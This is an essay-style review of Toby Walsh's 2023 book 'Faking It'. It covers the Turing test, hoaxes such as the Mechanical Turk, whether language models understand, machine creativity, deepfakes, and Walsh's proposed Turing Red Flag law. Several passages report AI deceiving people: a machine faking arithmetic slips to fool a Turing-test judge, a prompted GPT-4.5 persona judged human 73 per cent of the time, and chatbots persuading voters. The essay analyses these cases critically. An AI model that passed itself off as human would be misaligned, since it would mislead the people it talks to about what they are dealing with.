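# Toby Walsh's "Faking It: Artificial Intelligence in a Human World" (2023)

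## The book and what it means by "faking"

*Faking It: Artificial Intelligence in a Human World* (2023) is a book for general readers by Toby Walsh, a British computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at UNSW Sydney. Walsh has worked on AI for about forty years, much of that time on automated reasoning. He has also written several popular books and campaigned against autonomous weapons. *Faking It* came out less than a year after ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

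La Trobe University Press published *Faking It* in Australia on 10 October 2023, and The History Press published it in Britain on 2 November. Speaking Tiger published an Indian edition in New Delhi the same year, and Fabula a Ukrainian one in 2025. Of the ten chapters, "What's in a Name?" and "AI Hype" cover the field and its promises. "Faking Intelligence", "Faking People", "Faking Creativity" and "Deception" come next. Walsh compares machines with people in "The Artificial in AI" and "Beyond Intelligence", discusses the technology industry in "Fake Companies", and suggests remedies in "Defaking AI". The book requires no technical background. According to Startup Daily's *Book review* (2023), Walsh gives a history of AI but leaves out the detailed workings of neural networks.

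The preface begins with the sentence "This book is out of date." Walsh predicts that the issues will become more pressing because people will be deceived more and more "by fake AI and AI fakes". "AI fakes" are things like deepfakes, AI-made images or recordings of people doing things they never did. "Fake AI" most naturally means AI that is not really there. The phrase leaves out the subject of the book's main thesis, which is AI that exists and works, and it is less obvious what is fake about that.

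### Two senses of "artificial"

Walsh first made the argument in *The emperor's new opponent*, an essay published in the Australian magazine Griffith Review on 2 May 2023. It opens in 1809 with Napoleon losing a game of chess to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Later that month Walsh drew on the essay for a talk at the Sydney Writers' Festival, *Toby Walsh on the Artificial in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and announced that the book would come out in October. The essay's subtitle, the talk's title and the subtitle in an early listing of the book all contain the phrase "the artificial in artificial intelligence". Walsh uses the word "artificial" in two conflicting senses.

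Sometimes "faking" means *different*. In the talk, Walsh gave the octopus as an example. Our last common ancestor with it was barely multicellular, so its intelligence evolved separately from ours, and by Walsh's account about 60 per cent of its brain is in its legs. Yet octopuses can open screw-top jars, and one learned to put out a laboratory light by squirting water at it. Walsh expects machine intelligence to be foreign to us in a similar way. He also compared AI with flight. Aeroplanes and birds obey the same aerodynamics, but engineers settled on fixed wings and engines rather than the feathered, flapping wings that birds evolved.

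The book also draws more specific contrasts, many of which McFadzean (2024) quotes in *Book review*, published in the journal The Bottom Line. Computers run far faster than neurons and do not forget. Machine-learning programs typically need thousands of examples to learn a concept that a person can learn from one, and they do badly outside the material they trained on. They learn by back-propagation, a procedure for adjusting the strengths of a network's connections, which Walsh says the brain does not use. In an interview for the podcast Thriving on Overload, recorded shortly before the book was published, he added that changing one pixel in a picture of a stop sign may make a driverless car take it for a go sign, although a person would not notice the change.

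At other times "artificial" means *imitated*. In a passage that McFadzean quotes, Walsh writes that he was surprised to approve of the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. He approves because AI "is about imitating human intelligence". The organisers' proposal gives him some support, since they conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

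"Artificial" can mean fake, as in an artificial flower, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. Walsh's comparison of AI with flight fits the second sense, since a jet really does fly. So does his definition of AI as getting computers to do tasks that people need intelligence to do: perceiving, reasoning, acting and learning. The definition doesn't specify how the computer does them. In *Faking It*, a review for the trade magazine Books+Publishing, Morris remarked that machines may not need intelligence for these tasks at all. That is a fair reading, but it also means that a program that does the task fully meets the definition without faking anything.

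Walsh's best defence is his own one-sentence summary, late in the book, which a reader copied out on Goodreads. He says that AI is different from human intelligence, yet is often about "faking that human intelligence". On this account, the *human* part is fake. This fits what he said elsewhere in 2023. On Thriving on Overload he accepted "alien" as a description of AI, meaning that it is intelligent but not sentient (it has no experiences such as pain or pleasure). At the festival he said that machines already beat people at chess and at reading X-rays. His summary fits less well with the early Goodreads listing, which says AI is about "pretending to be intelligent". The narrower claim, that people are building something unlike themselves and making it look human, is much easier to defend.

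### Turing's game and the "original sin"

Walsh traces the habit back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who asked in a 1950 paper whether machines can think. Turing replaced that question with one based on a Victorian parlour game, rather than try to define "machine" or "think". In the game, as IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes it, a man and a woman sit in different rooms and exchange handwritten notes with a judge, who has to work out which is which. In Turing's version, a machine takes one of the places. As Walsh paraphrases it, if the judge cannot tell the machine from the person after a typed conversation, we might as well call the machine intelligent. Turing called this the imitation game, and it is now usually known as the Turing test.

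To win Turing's game, the machine has to mislead the judge. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. On Thriving on Overload, Walsh described a computer faking this kind of arithmetic slip so that the judge would take it for a human. He called the test a game of deceit and an "original sin" that goes back to the beginning of the field. Startup Daily reports the same phrase from the book.

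This is a doubtful account of what Turing was doing. Cambridge Blog's *Into the Intro* (2016), an extract from a book on the imitation game, says plainly that Turing never offered the game as a test of human-level or even human-like intelligence. He offered it in place of the question "Can machines think?" Prospect's *The AI delusion* treats the game as a thought experiment about evidence. If nothing in a machine's answers distinguishes it from a person, what grounds are left for denying that it thinks? We judge other people's minds from the outside in much the same way. On this reading, the deliberate mistake only stops the judge from identifying the machine by its speed at sums, which has little to do with thinking.

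A second difficulty is that much of the field never tried to make machines pass for human. Prospect notes that AI researchers now give little weight to the Turing test. Walsh's own specialty, automated reasoning, produces programs that check proofs and solve scheduling problems, and nobody mistakes those for a person. "Original sin" describes the line of conversational programs from the 1960s to ChatGPT better than it describes AI as a whole, though that line is the one most people encounter. The complaint is still current. *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* (Sandle, 2026) reviews a newer book with a similar target.

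### Hoax, simulation and impersonation

Walsh uses the word "faking" for at least three different things: hoax, simulation and impersonation. The division and the names are not his.

In a *hoax*, a hidden person does the work and the machine gets the credit. Resident Judge's *Faking It* (2026), a blog review, lists several of the book's cases. The Mechanical Turk debuted in 1770 and toured Europe and the Americas with a chess player hidden inside. A museum fire destroyed it in 1854. An operator in another room controlled Mephisto, an 1876 chess machine, through an electromechanical link. When Elon Musk announced a Tesla robot in 2021, the company had not yet built one, and the robot on show was a person in a white bodysuit. Walsh's interviewer on Thriving on Overload mentioned a commercial version, in which companies claim to run on AI but have people do the work.

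In a *simulation*, the machine does perform the task, but without the understanding or feeling that a person would bring to it. A chess program is one example. Another is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s as a parody of a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and answered from a stock of prepared phrases. The program produced the replies itself, but it did not understand the troubles that people were typing in.

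*Impersonation* means passing off a machine as a human being, or its output as a human's work. On the podcast, Walsh gave the example of a business that has an AI answer the telephone without telling the caller. He has proposed a law against this. His weaker example was that ChatGPT spells out its answers word by word, as if someone were typing. He mistakenly said that the program has the whole answer ready within milliseconds and could show it at once. A language model produces its text one word or piece of a word at a time, so the gradual display mostly reflects how the program works.

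Each accusation of faking requires different evidence. Inspecting how the machine works can expose a hoax. Showing that a performance is only a simulation is much harder, because it requires saying what understanding is and arguing that the machine lacks it. Impersonation depends on what the user was told and hardly at all on the machine's abilities, since an AI posing as a waiter can still book a table correctly.

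So we can't conclude anything about simulation from a hoax. The man in the Turk does not make Deep Blue's chess fake. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its own moves in the games, and they were good enough to win. Similarly, an actor in a bodysuit is not evidence about whether some other robot can really walk. Parry (2024), in *Faking It by Toby Walsh*, calls the Turk a perfect metaphor for the technological trickery that Walsh describes. It is a good metaphor for a company with workers hidden behind its "AI", but a misleading one for a chatbot, because the complaint about the chatbot is that there is no one inside, while the Turk's trick was to hide a person.

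One example in the book's history shows how broadly "faking" can be used. Turing wrote a chess program before he had a computer that could run it, so he worked through its calculations with pen and paper. Resident Judge reports this among the fakes, next to the Turk and Mephisto, but it is nearly the opposite of the Turk, whose skill came from a human chess player inside the cabinet. Turing's program determined the moves and he only did the clerical work, so it is hard to see what was fake about the chess.

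ELIZA is a more interesting case because the public fooled itself. Weizenbaum did not intend to pass the program off as a person, but people confided in it anyway, and others saw a use for it in real therapy. Weizenbaum was horrified, according to Eye, and spent the rest of his life criticizing AI.

Walsh's best reply is that, despite the differences between the three cases, people misjudge the machine in all of them, and for much the same reason. We have only known other people to play chess or hold a conversation, so when a machine does either, we assume it has other human traits too. This is anthropomorphism, attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to something that is not human. Walsh warns, in a passage McFadzean quotes, that we tend to trust someone who can fake one intelligent task with other tasks too, and that doing so with AI could be a serious mistake. People could easily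 make this mistake even with Deep Blue, which involved no deception. Walsh points out that world-class chess brought no progress on programs that could fold a shirt or follow a metaphor in a sonnet.

The reply works, but it puts the fault with the observer instead of the machine. It is also weaker against a system that does many things than against one that only plays chess. When the same program can write a letter, translate it and find the mistake in a sum, success at one task is at least some evidence of how it will do at the next.

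### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Apple Books carries two blurbs, which the publisher chose for their praise. Nathan Smith of The Saturday Paper liked its "breezy style". Kurt Johnson of The Age enjoyed the "whistlestop tour" of AI's "grifts and false dawns" and compared ELIZA's conversation to that of a "tuned-out coworker". On Goodreads, about two-thirds of some 150 readers gave the book four or five stars.

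Kulshrestha (2025), in *Faking it*, a journal review of the Indian edition, praised the book but thought it oversimplified consciousness and creativity, both of which are still debated. A Goodreads reader called Shane found it basic and repetitive, and pointed out that Walsh tells his colleagues to stop anthropomorphising their technology but elsewhere jokingly calls a Google chatbot a "serial liar", which shows how hard the habit is to drop.

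The most common complaint is that the book dated quickly, a complaint Walsh made himself in the preface. Within weeks of publication, a Goodreads reviewer, Manny, put the book's sample questions to a newer version of ChatGPT and found that it answered nearly all of them correctly. Walsh replied that he had run them on an older model in March 2023 and that the publishing schedule had left no time for changes. In its review of the Ukrainian edition, ITC.ua called rapid obsolescence the book's biggest weakness. By August 2026, the blogger Resident Judge felt that events were moving much faster than Walsh had described, and wondered whether he still stood by 2062, the year he had once predicted machines would match human intelligence. The blogger still agreed with him that AI is not the same as human intelligence, and gave the book eight out of ten.

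## Do language models understand, and can they create?

Walsh argues that AI only simulates human intelligence, and his main evidence is how language models work. According to the publisher's blurb, programs such as ChatGPT "lack true understanding, sentience and common sense". These are three separate claims, and some have held up better than others since 2023.

### The autocomplete argument

In his festival talk of May 2023, Walsh compared ChatGPT with the autocomplete function on a phone. If you type "ap", the phone offers "apple", because its dictionary lists that as the most common way to finish. A chatbot does this on a far larger scale. Its makers have poured in more or less the whole internet, so it can complete a paragraph or a page as well as a word. The argument goes like this:

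1. A chatbot predicts probable text, as autocomplete does.
2. What is probable is not always true.
3. Therefore, a chatbot does not know what it is saying.

Walsh reaches the same conclusion in the book. In a passage that Resident Judge quotes, he writes that "chatbots don't understand language" and that vision algorithms don't really recognise objects either.

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it guesses the hidden next token in a stretch of text, and its connections are then adjusted to improve the guess. *How to outwit generative AI* points out that every guess in training has a right answer, the hidden token, but there is no such answer to check against once people start using the model.

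To write a reply, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1 (the figures are invented). A setting called *temperature* controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives the first column below. At a temperature of 2, the program takes square roots instead.

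| Token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

At temperature 2, this model would name the wrong city more than half the time, although it assigns the right one the highest probability. So a false answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact.

On Thriving on Overload, Walsh explained that a model that always chose the most likely words would be boring. He also criticised OpenAI for hiding the probabilities of ChatGPT's words. ChatGPT makes things up in a confident tone, he said, when it could colour its text to show which parts are nearly certain. This is a sensible idea, but a token's probability depends partly on wording. The probability of "Canberra" might fall because the model could start with "the" instead, as in "the city of Canberra", even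 though it is no less reliable about the capital.

Walsh's mistaken remark that ChatGPT only pretends to type comes from the same interview. Neither Startup Daily nor Resident Judge reports that the mistake is in the book, so it may have been a slip in conversation.

### Does prediction rule out understanding?

The second premise is true. The first is true of how models start out, but "as autocomplete does" is misleading. A phone can look up how often people finish "ap" with "apple", but most pages of text have only ever occurred once, so a model can't look up how they usually continue. It has to work out a continuation from what it has learned. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel whose last sentence names the murderer. Predicting that name well requires following the plot. AI companies also train models further by rewarding correct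 solutions to problems in mathematics and programming, whether or not those are the solutions most people would write.

The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. "It predicts text" describes the task a model was trained on, but not what the model developed to do it, which could be anything from a table of frequencies to something worth calling understanding.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model supplied a second line ending in "rabbit". Inside the network, activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it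 wrote a line leading up to "green". The model was choosing its words partly to suit a word that was still some way off. (So there is a grain of truth in the remark about typing: the poem isn't ready, but the rhyme may be.)

A language model that plans a rhyme clearly has something underneath its language. This counts against a claim that the University of Sydney (2026) published in January, that for language models "language is the intelligence" and there is nothing underneath. But planning a rhyme is a small thing, and a sceptic could accept that the model does it and still deny that it knows what a rabbit is.

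Turing proposed judging understanding by behaviour. In his 1950 paper, he imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, asking, for instance, whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". He observed that examiners already used oral examinations to find out whether a student understood something or had "learnt it parrot fashion". Chatbots can now get through this sort of examination quite easily.

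Walsh has a good reply, which he gave on the podcast Skeptiko in late 2024. He said that when a model passes a bar or medical exam, a close look often turns up near-copies of the questions in its training data. He called most of what the models did "smart information retrieval". As evidence, he said that a model could learn to multiply three-digit numbers from examples, but then make up the answers for four-digit ones. His theoretical argument was that a model does a fixed amount of work before it answers, but long multiplication takes more work as the numbers get longer, so no fixed amount can be enough for all of them.

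The theoretical argument is right about a single token. But a model that writes out its intermediate steps performs a new round of computation for each token, so the total computation grows with the length of the text. Walsh acknowledged this technique, known as chain of thought, but doubted that it would be enough and expected serious multi-step reasoning to need a new architecture.

Research mathematics tests both of Walsh's points, since nobody can retrieve a proof that doesn't yet exist. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of an 1859 conjecture about how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson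 (2026) made fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 nickname for language models that expresses much the same idea as Walsh's autocomplete. "Information retrieval" is no longer a reasonable description of what these models do.

A defender of Walsh could say that the models produced only probable text and Lean established that it was true. This is partly right, because probable text can still be false. Aaronson notes that people have had to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, and none that had them. But a checker can only reject bad proofs, not find good ones, and text that was merely plausible would not pass millions of lines of checking.

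Walsh's strongest remaining argument is that language models lack experience of the world. In a passage quoted by Resident Judge, he writes that most AI "isn't embodied and situated in the world". A model trained on text can learn how the word "rain" relates to "umbrella" and "flood" without ever experiencing rain. This matters least in mathematics, because no one has physical experience of a prime number. So the proofs show that models can reason very well, but not that they grasp rain as a person does. If that is what "understand" means, Walsh may still be right, though this is a much narrower claim than that chatbots have no idea what they are saying.

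### Brittleness

Walsh's other evidence is that machines fail in ways people don't. Besides the stop sign altered by one pixel, the book describes a vision system that mistakes a Chihuahua for an ostrich after someone changes a few pixels, according to ITC.ua. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*. Startup Daily reports more generally that human intelligence tends to "degrade gracefully", while machine intelligence can break suddenly.

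On Thriving on Overload, Walsh compared adversarial examples to optical illusions. Illusions regularly fool people, but nobody concludes that people can't see. Different tricks fool machines, which is good evidence that their vision works differently from ours, but weaker evidence that they don't recognise anything.

The problem today is that models answer easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple. In one, models had to count how many of the coffee mugs shown had no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

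Most of the fall is arithmetic rather than a sign of a hidden weakness. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). A person with the same error rate would do no better. The distribution of the errors is more informative, because Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and then miscount mugs has an odd mix of abilities by human standards, as Walsh's octopus example would lead one to expect.

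Language models have nearly caught up with people on trick questions in text. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning, including social situations. Its team used to say that ordinary people beat every model. The website now shows that claim crossed out, along with the score of 81.9 per cent for Claude Fable, then the top model. The figure for people, 83.7 per cent, has not been crossed out, but it comes from only nine participants, so the exact gap was never reliable.

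Walsh's warning still holds in practice. Someone who relies on a system thousands of times a day will often encounter the 3 per cent, and the system's brilliant work elsewhere doesn't help predict where it will occur.

### Feelings and rights

Psychologists distinguish intellectual, emotional and social intelligence, and according to Resident Judge, Walsh thinks AI has only the first. He explained on Thriving on Overload that before saying something hurtful, he can ask himself how he would feel if someone said it to him. This works because other people share his biology and have similar emotional lives. A machine has no feelings to consult, so it can only fake empathy, as when ChatGPT apologises for an error, promises not to repeat it and then repeats it.

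This confuses knowing that a remark will hurt someone with minding that it will. A person can judge what will hurt by consulting their own feelings, but a model can learn this from millions of descriptions of people being hurt, and it may do better than a tactless person. The empty apology is, however, a fair example of not minding. Embarrassment gives a person a reason to change, but ChatGPT produced the words of an apology without anything that made it behave differently afterwards.

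Whether a machine could mind anything is a question about sentience, not understanding. A mouse can suffer but can't follow a proof, and an AI might follow proofs without feeling anything. Walsh makes this distinction when he says AI is intelligent but not sentient.

Walsh writes that robots need rights "about as much as your toaster does", and that only beings capable of pain and suffering should have rights. That principle is common in ethics, but the comparison adds a factual claim, that machines are no more likely to be sentient than a toaster is. Kulshrestha objects that scientists and philosophers are still actively debating machine consciousness. Walsh sounds less certain in conversation. On Thriving on Overload he said that AI was not sentient "as far as we can tell, at least today", and in a later discussion with the novelist Jeanette Winterson, UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of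 AI*, he said that science had made very little progress on consciousness. If he believes that, he can't be as sure about future robots as he is about toasters.

Walsh gave an argument for his view both to Winterson and on Skeptiko. He can't observe anyone else's consciousness, but other people look and behave like him, so the simplest explanation is that they have inner lives like his. The simplest explanation of a talking robot is that it is running a program. Simplicity doesn't really settle this, because one could equally say that a person is just running on neurons. The argument depends on people's similar bodies and shared evolutionary history, and the absence of these is more a reason to be unsure about unfamiliar minds than to rule them out.

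After reading about octopuses for the book, Walsh decided that he could never eat one again. He was impressed by what they do, such as using tools and escaping from tanks, despite how little their minds resemble ours. The best reason to treat a chatbot's behavior differently is that, unlike an octopus, it has trained on countless human descriptions of pain and joy, so it would talk fluently about feelings whether or not it had any. That makes its words very poor evidence of sentience, and Walsh is right not to be moved by them, though this doesn't show that sentience is absent.

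### DABUS and the question of creativity

Walsh's main example of machine creativity is DABUS, an AI system whose creator, Stephen Thaler, named it as the inventor on patent applications. One was for a light that flashes in an irregular, fractal pattern to attract attention. Another was for a container whose fractal surface has a very large area, which Walsh says would make the contents easy to heat.

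Walsh told Thriving on Overload that DABUS combined concepts exhaustively, including in ways a person would dismiss as silly. But the number of combinations is infinite, so somebody has to decide which are interesting, and Thaler did that by repeatedly choosing which branch to explore. On this view, Thaler was the inventor and DABUS was an assistant. Thaler has maintained that DABUS came up with the ideas itself.

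The courts have mostly ruled against Thaler. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court overturned the decision the next year. A US appeals court also ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in December 2023, two months after the book came out. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention is new. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor but let Thaler name himself with a note that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. That is close to Walsh's description. The rulings are little help on the question of creativity, though, because the courts were interpreting the word "inventor" in patent law and did not have to decide who had the idea.

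Walsh's general view, in Kulshrestha's summary, is that AI only recombines the data it trained on and can't get beyond it. In the discussion with Winterson, Walsh cited Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything. But a great deal of human creativity is recombination too. Winterson said that people excel at leaps between things that seemed unconnected. An OpenAI model made such a leap in May 2026, when it disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. If that proof is only recombination, then many of the best proofs by human mathematicians are too.

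OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 is harder still to fit into Walsh's account. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture as, roughly, the claim that even a poor approximate solution to a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard to find. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information so that it can be tested with a few spot checks. It was neither of the codes she would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness".

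Moshkovitz also thought the paper was horribly written, with irrelevant citations and earlier results used without explanation. She needed an AI model to gather its claims into a form she could follow. The proof is correct and original but poorly explained. These flaws do not support the claim that AI can only rearrange its data, because a leading expert on the problem did not recognise the central idea.

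Part of Walsh's division of labour still holds, since people posed the Unique Games Conjecture and decided that it mattered. Moshkovitz imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. But in the DABUS story the human also supplied judgement along the way. It is hard to see human taste behind this construction, which struck an expert as alien.

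Art is different because it has no proof checker. Walsh read Winterson a passage by the musician Nick Cave about the ChatGPT songs in his style that people kept sending him. Cave says songs come out of suffering and "data doesn't suffer". Winterson disagreed. She found most of ChatGPT's writing banal, including a sonnet in one of Walsh's books, but had publicly praised a short story by an OpenAI model. She said the story had structure and that she would have been happy to work on it with a student.

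Blind tests suggest that quality no longer reliably distinguishes human writing from a machine's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had chatbots and professionally trained writers imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the chatbots worked from prompts alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its versions for both style and quality. The task was imitation, which is what Cave accuses ChatGPT of, so the result doesn't show that a model can write in a voice of its own.

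A better result wouldn't persuade Cave either. He allows that a machine might one day write a song that is indistinguishable on the surface from an original, but he objects to where such a song comes from. Listeners can reasonably care about that, though their concern is about what they want from songs and doesn't limit what a machine can write.

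## Machines that pass for people, and the law Walsh proposed

Walsh was more worried about people mistaking a machine for a human when money or votes are at stake than about Nick Cave's listeners, who lose little if they can't tell who wrote a song. He spent much of his festival talk in May 2023 on such mistakes, and *Faking It* proposes a law to prevent them.

### Cloned voices and fake photographs

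AI has made forgery quick and easy. Walsh told the festival audience that he had cloned his own voice in a few minutes. Microsoft claimed to have a tool that could do it from three seconds of speech, which a caller could record from an answerphone greeting. Anyone could make a convincing photograph by typing a description of it. Two such pictures, of the Pope in a white puffer jacket and of New York police arresting Donald Trump, had gone viral that spring. The day before the talk, a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly pushed down the US stock market.

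Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, made the best-known Trump pictures with an image generator and said so when he posted them on Twitter. Other people then shared them without his caption. This is a problem for any law that relies on labels, because even if the maker labels a picture honestly, others can share it without the label.

Walsh advised people to consider that anything they had not seen or heard in person might be fake, and to ask whether they trusted the source. That is sensible, but as Walsh recognised, widespread doubt also helps people who want to deny real evidence. He said Trump had dismissed a genuine recording of his offensive remarks about women as a deepfake. This isn't quite right, because Trump admitted to the remarks and apologised in October 2016, before the word "deepfake" existed. The New York Times reported a year later that he was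 privately suggesting the voice was not his. A clearer case is Trump's claim in August 2024 that a real photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who falsely called a scandal story misinformation gained some support if the evidence was a written report, but not if it was a video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common, so video evidence may be less effective against the tactic now.

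Fraudsters have already used AI to impersonate people, as Walsh feared. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

### The "Trump bot" and the elections

Walsh's most elaborate scenario was a "Trump bot". Someone would train a chatbot on Trump's tweets and speeches, connect it to a clone of his voice and have it phone every voter in the United States for a two-way conversation. His opponents could use the same bot to put voters off, and Walsh said there was "nothing you can do against that".

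The closest thing to this in 2024 was a much cruder recorded call, which thousands of people in New Hampshire received in January. In it, a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. It also ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so most such calls to mobile phones require the recipient's consent. The commission could therefore act against such calls, at least when the authorities could find the caller.

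Researchers who looked for a wider effect in 2024 found little. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that people could have made similarly misleading content cheaply without AI in the other half. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the US election result, but added that data on how such material affects voters was scarce. These findings are a good reason to doubt the more dramatic predictions, though they can't rule out small effects.

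AI content was far more common in the US midterms of November 2026. Fortune reported in October that campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-made advertisements. By then, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it. Some only used AI in place of stock footage, but one contained a fabricated monologue attributed to a Senate candidate in Texas. Walsh was right that campaigns would use these tools and would often not say so, though these figures do not indicate how many votes changed.

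*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, provides better evidence on the conversational part of Walsh's scenario. Before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. A real campaign's bot would probably have less effect, because people can hang up when it phones them. But the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded some of them anyway. The Trump bot's cloned voice may therefore matter less than its conversation, and a law that only required the bot to identify itself might leave much of its influence intact.

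### Can people still tell?

Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2017) considered this far too easy for the machine. A chatbot had fooled a third of its judges in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes, and by changing the subject when a judge asked about the weather. Walsh suggested 30-minute conversations on topics set by an outsider, with the machine imitating a college-educated adult. He thought a machine compared with one person should pass only if judges choose it as the human half the time, as they would by guessing.

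Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used this one-person, one-machine format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants were undergraduates in San Diego and people recruited online. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then said which was the person. The researchers told some programs to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

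| Program | Instructions to play a person | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time. That is well above Walsh's 50 per cent mark, though the judges had only a sixth of the time he wanted, and the model used a persona, which he might have considered a trick. Without the persona, judges chose the same model only 36 per cent of the time. Its ability to pass for human depended heavily on someone telling it to, which supports Walsh's view that the law should cover how people design these systems.

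The models in the study are now old, and its judges knew that one of the two was a machine. Someone answering the telephone has no such warning. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 per cent of the time.

### The Turing Red Flag law

Walsh had proposed his remedy eight years before the book. Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, named it after Turing and Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of a motorised vehicle. It is an odd law to hold up as a model, as Walsh knew. He noted that the railways profited from it and that it restricted vehicles more than safety required. He wanted to keep the idea behind it, that the public should have warning of a new technology's dangers until society has adjusted.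 (Parliament dropped the flag itself in 1878, although someone still had to walk in front until 1896.)

The proposed law has two parts:

1. **Design.** People should build an autonomous system so that others are unlikely to mistake it for anything else. By "autonomous" Walsh roughly means free to act independently in some way, as a self-driving car is when it picks its route.
2. **Self-identification.** The system should identify itself at the start of any interaction.

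A telephone bot that announces itself and then sighs and says "um" would satisfy the second part but arguably not the first. Walsh compared the first part to a 2004 California law that bans the public display of toy guns unless they are clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers don't mistake them for real guns. The second part also covers machines dealing with each other. If you sent a bot to negotiate the price of a car, and the seller was also a bot, the seller would have to identify itself as one.

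In one of his four cases, Walsh suggested that self-driving cars carry special plates, as learner drivers do, or a flashing magenta light. Other drivers could then expect the car to stop at a red light and not to pull out aggressively at a junction. But drivers who know the car will always give way can take advantage of it. Mercedes-Benz later adopted a version of the idea, and in 2023 got permission in California and Nevada to fit turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself.

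Walsh's second case was voice assistants. When he asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. Walsh thought this set a dangerous precedent, though few adults would have been fooled. He worried more about people with dementia, and about children such as his five-year-old daughter, whose doll answered questions through Siri.

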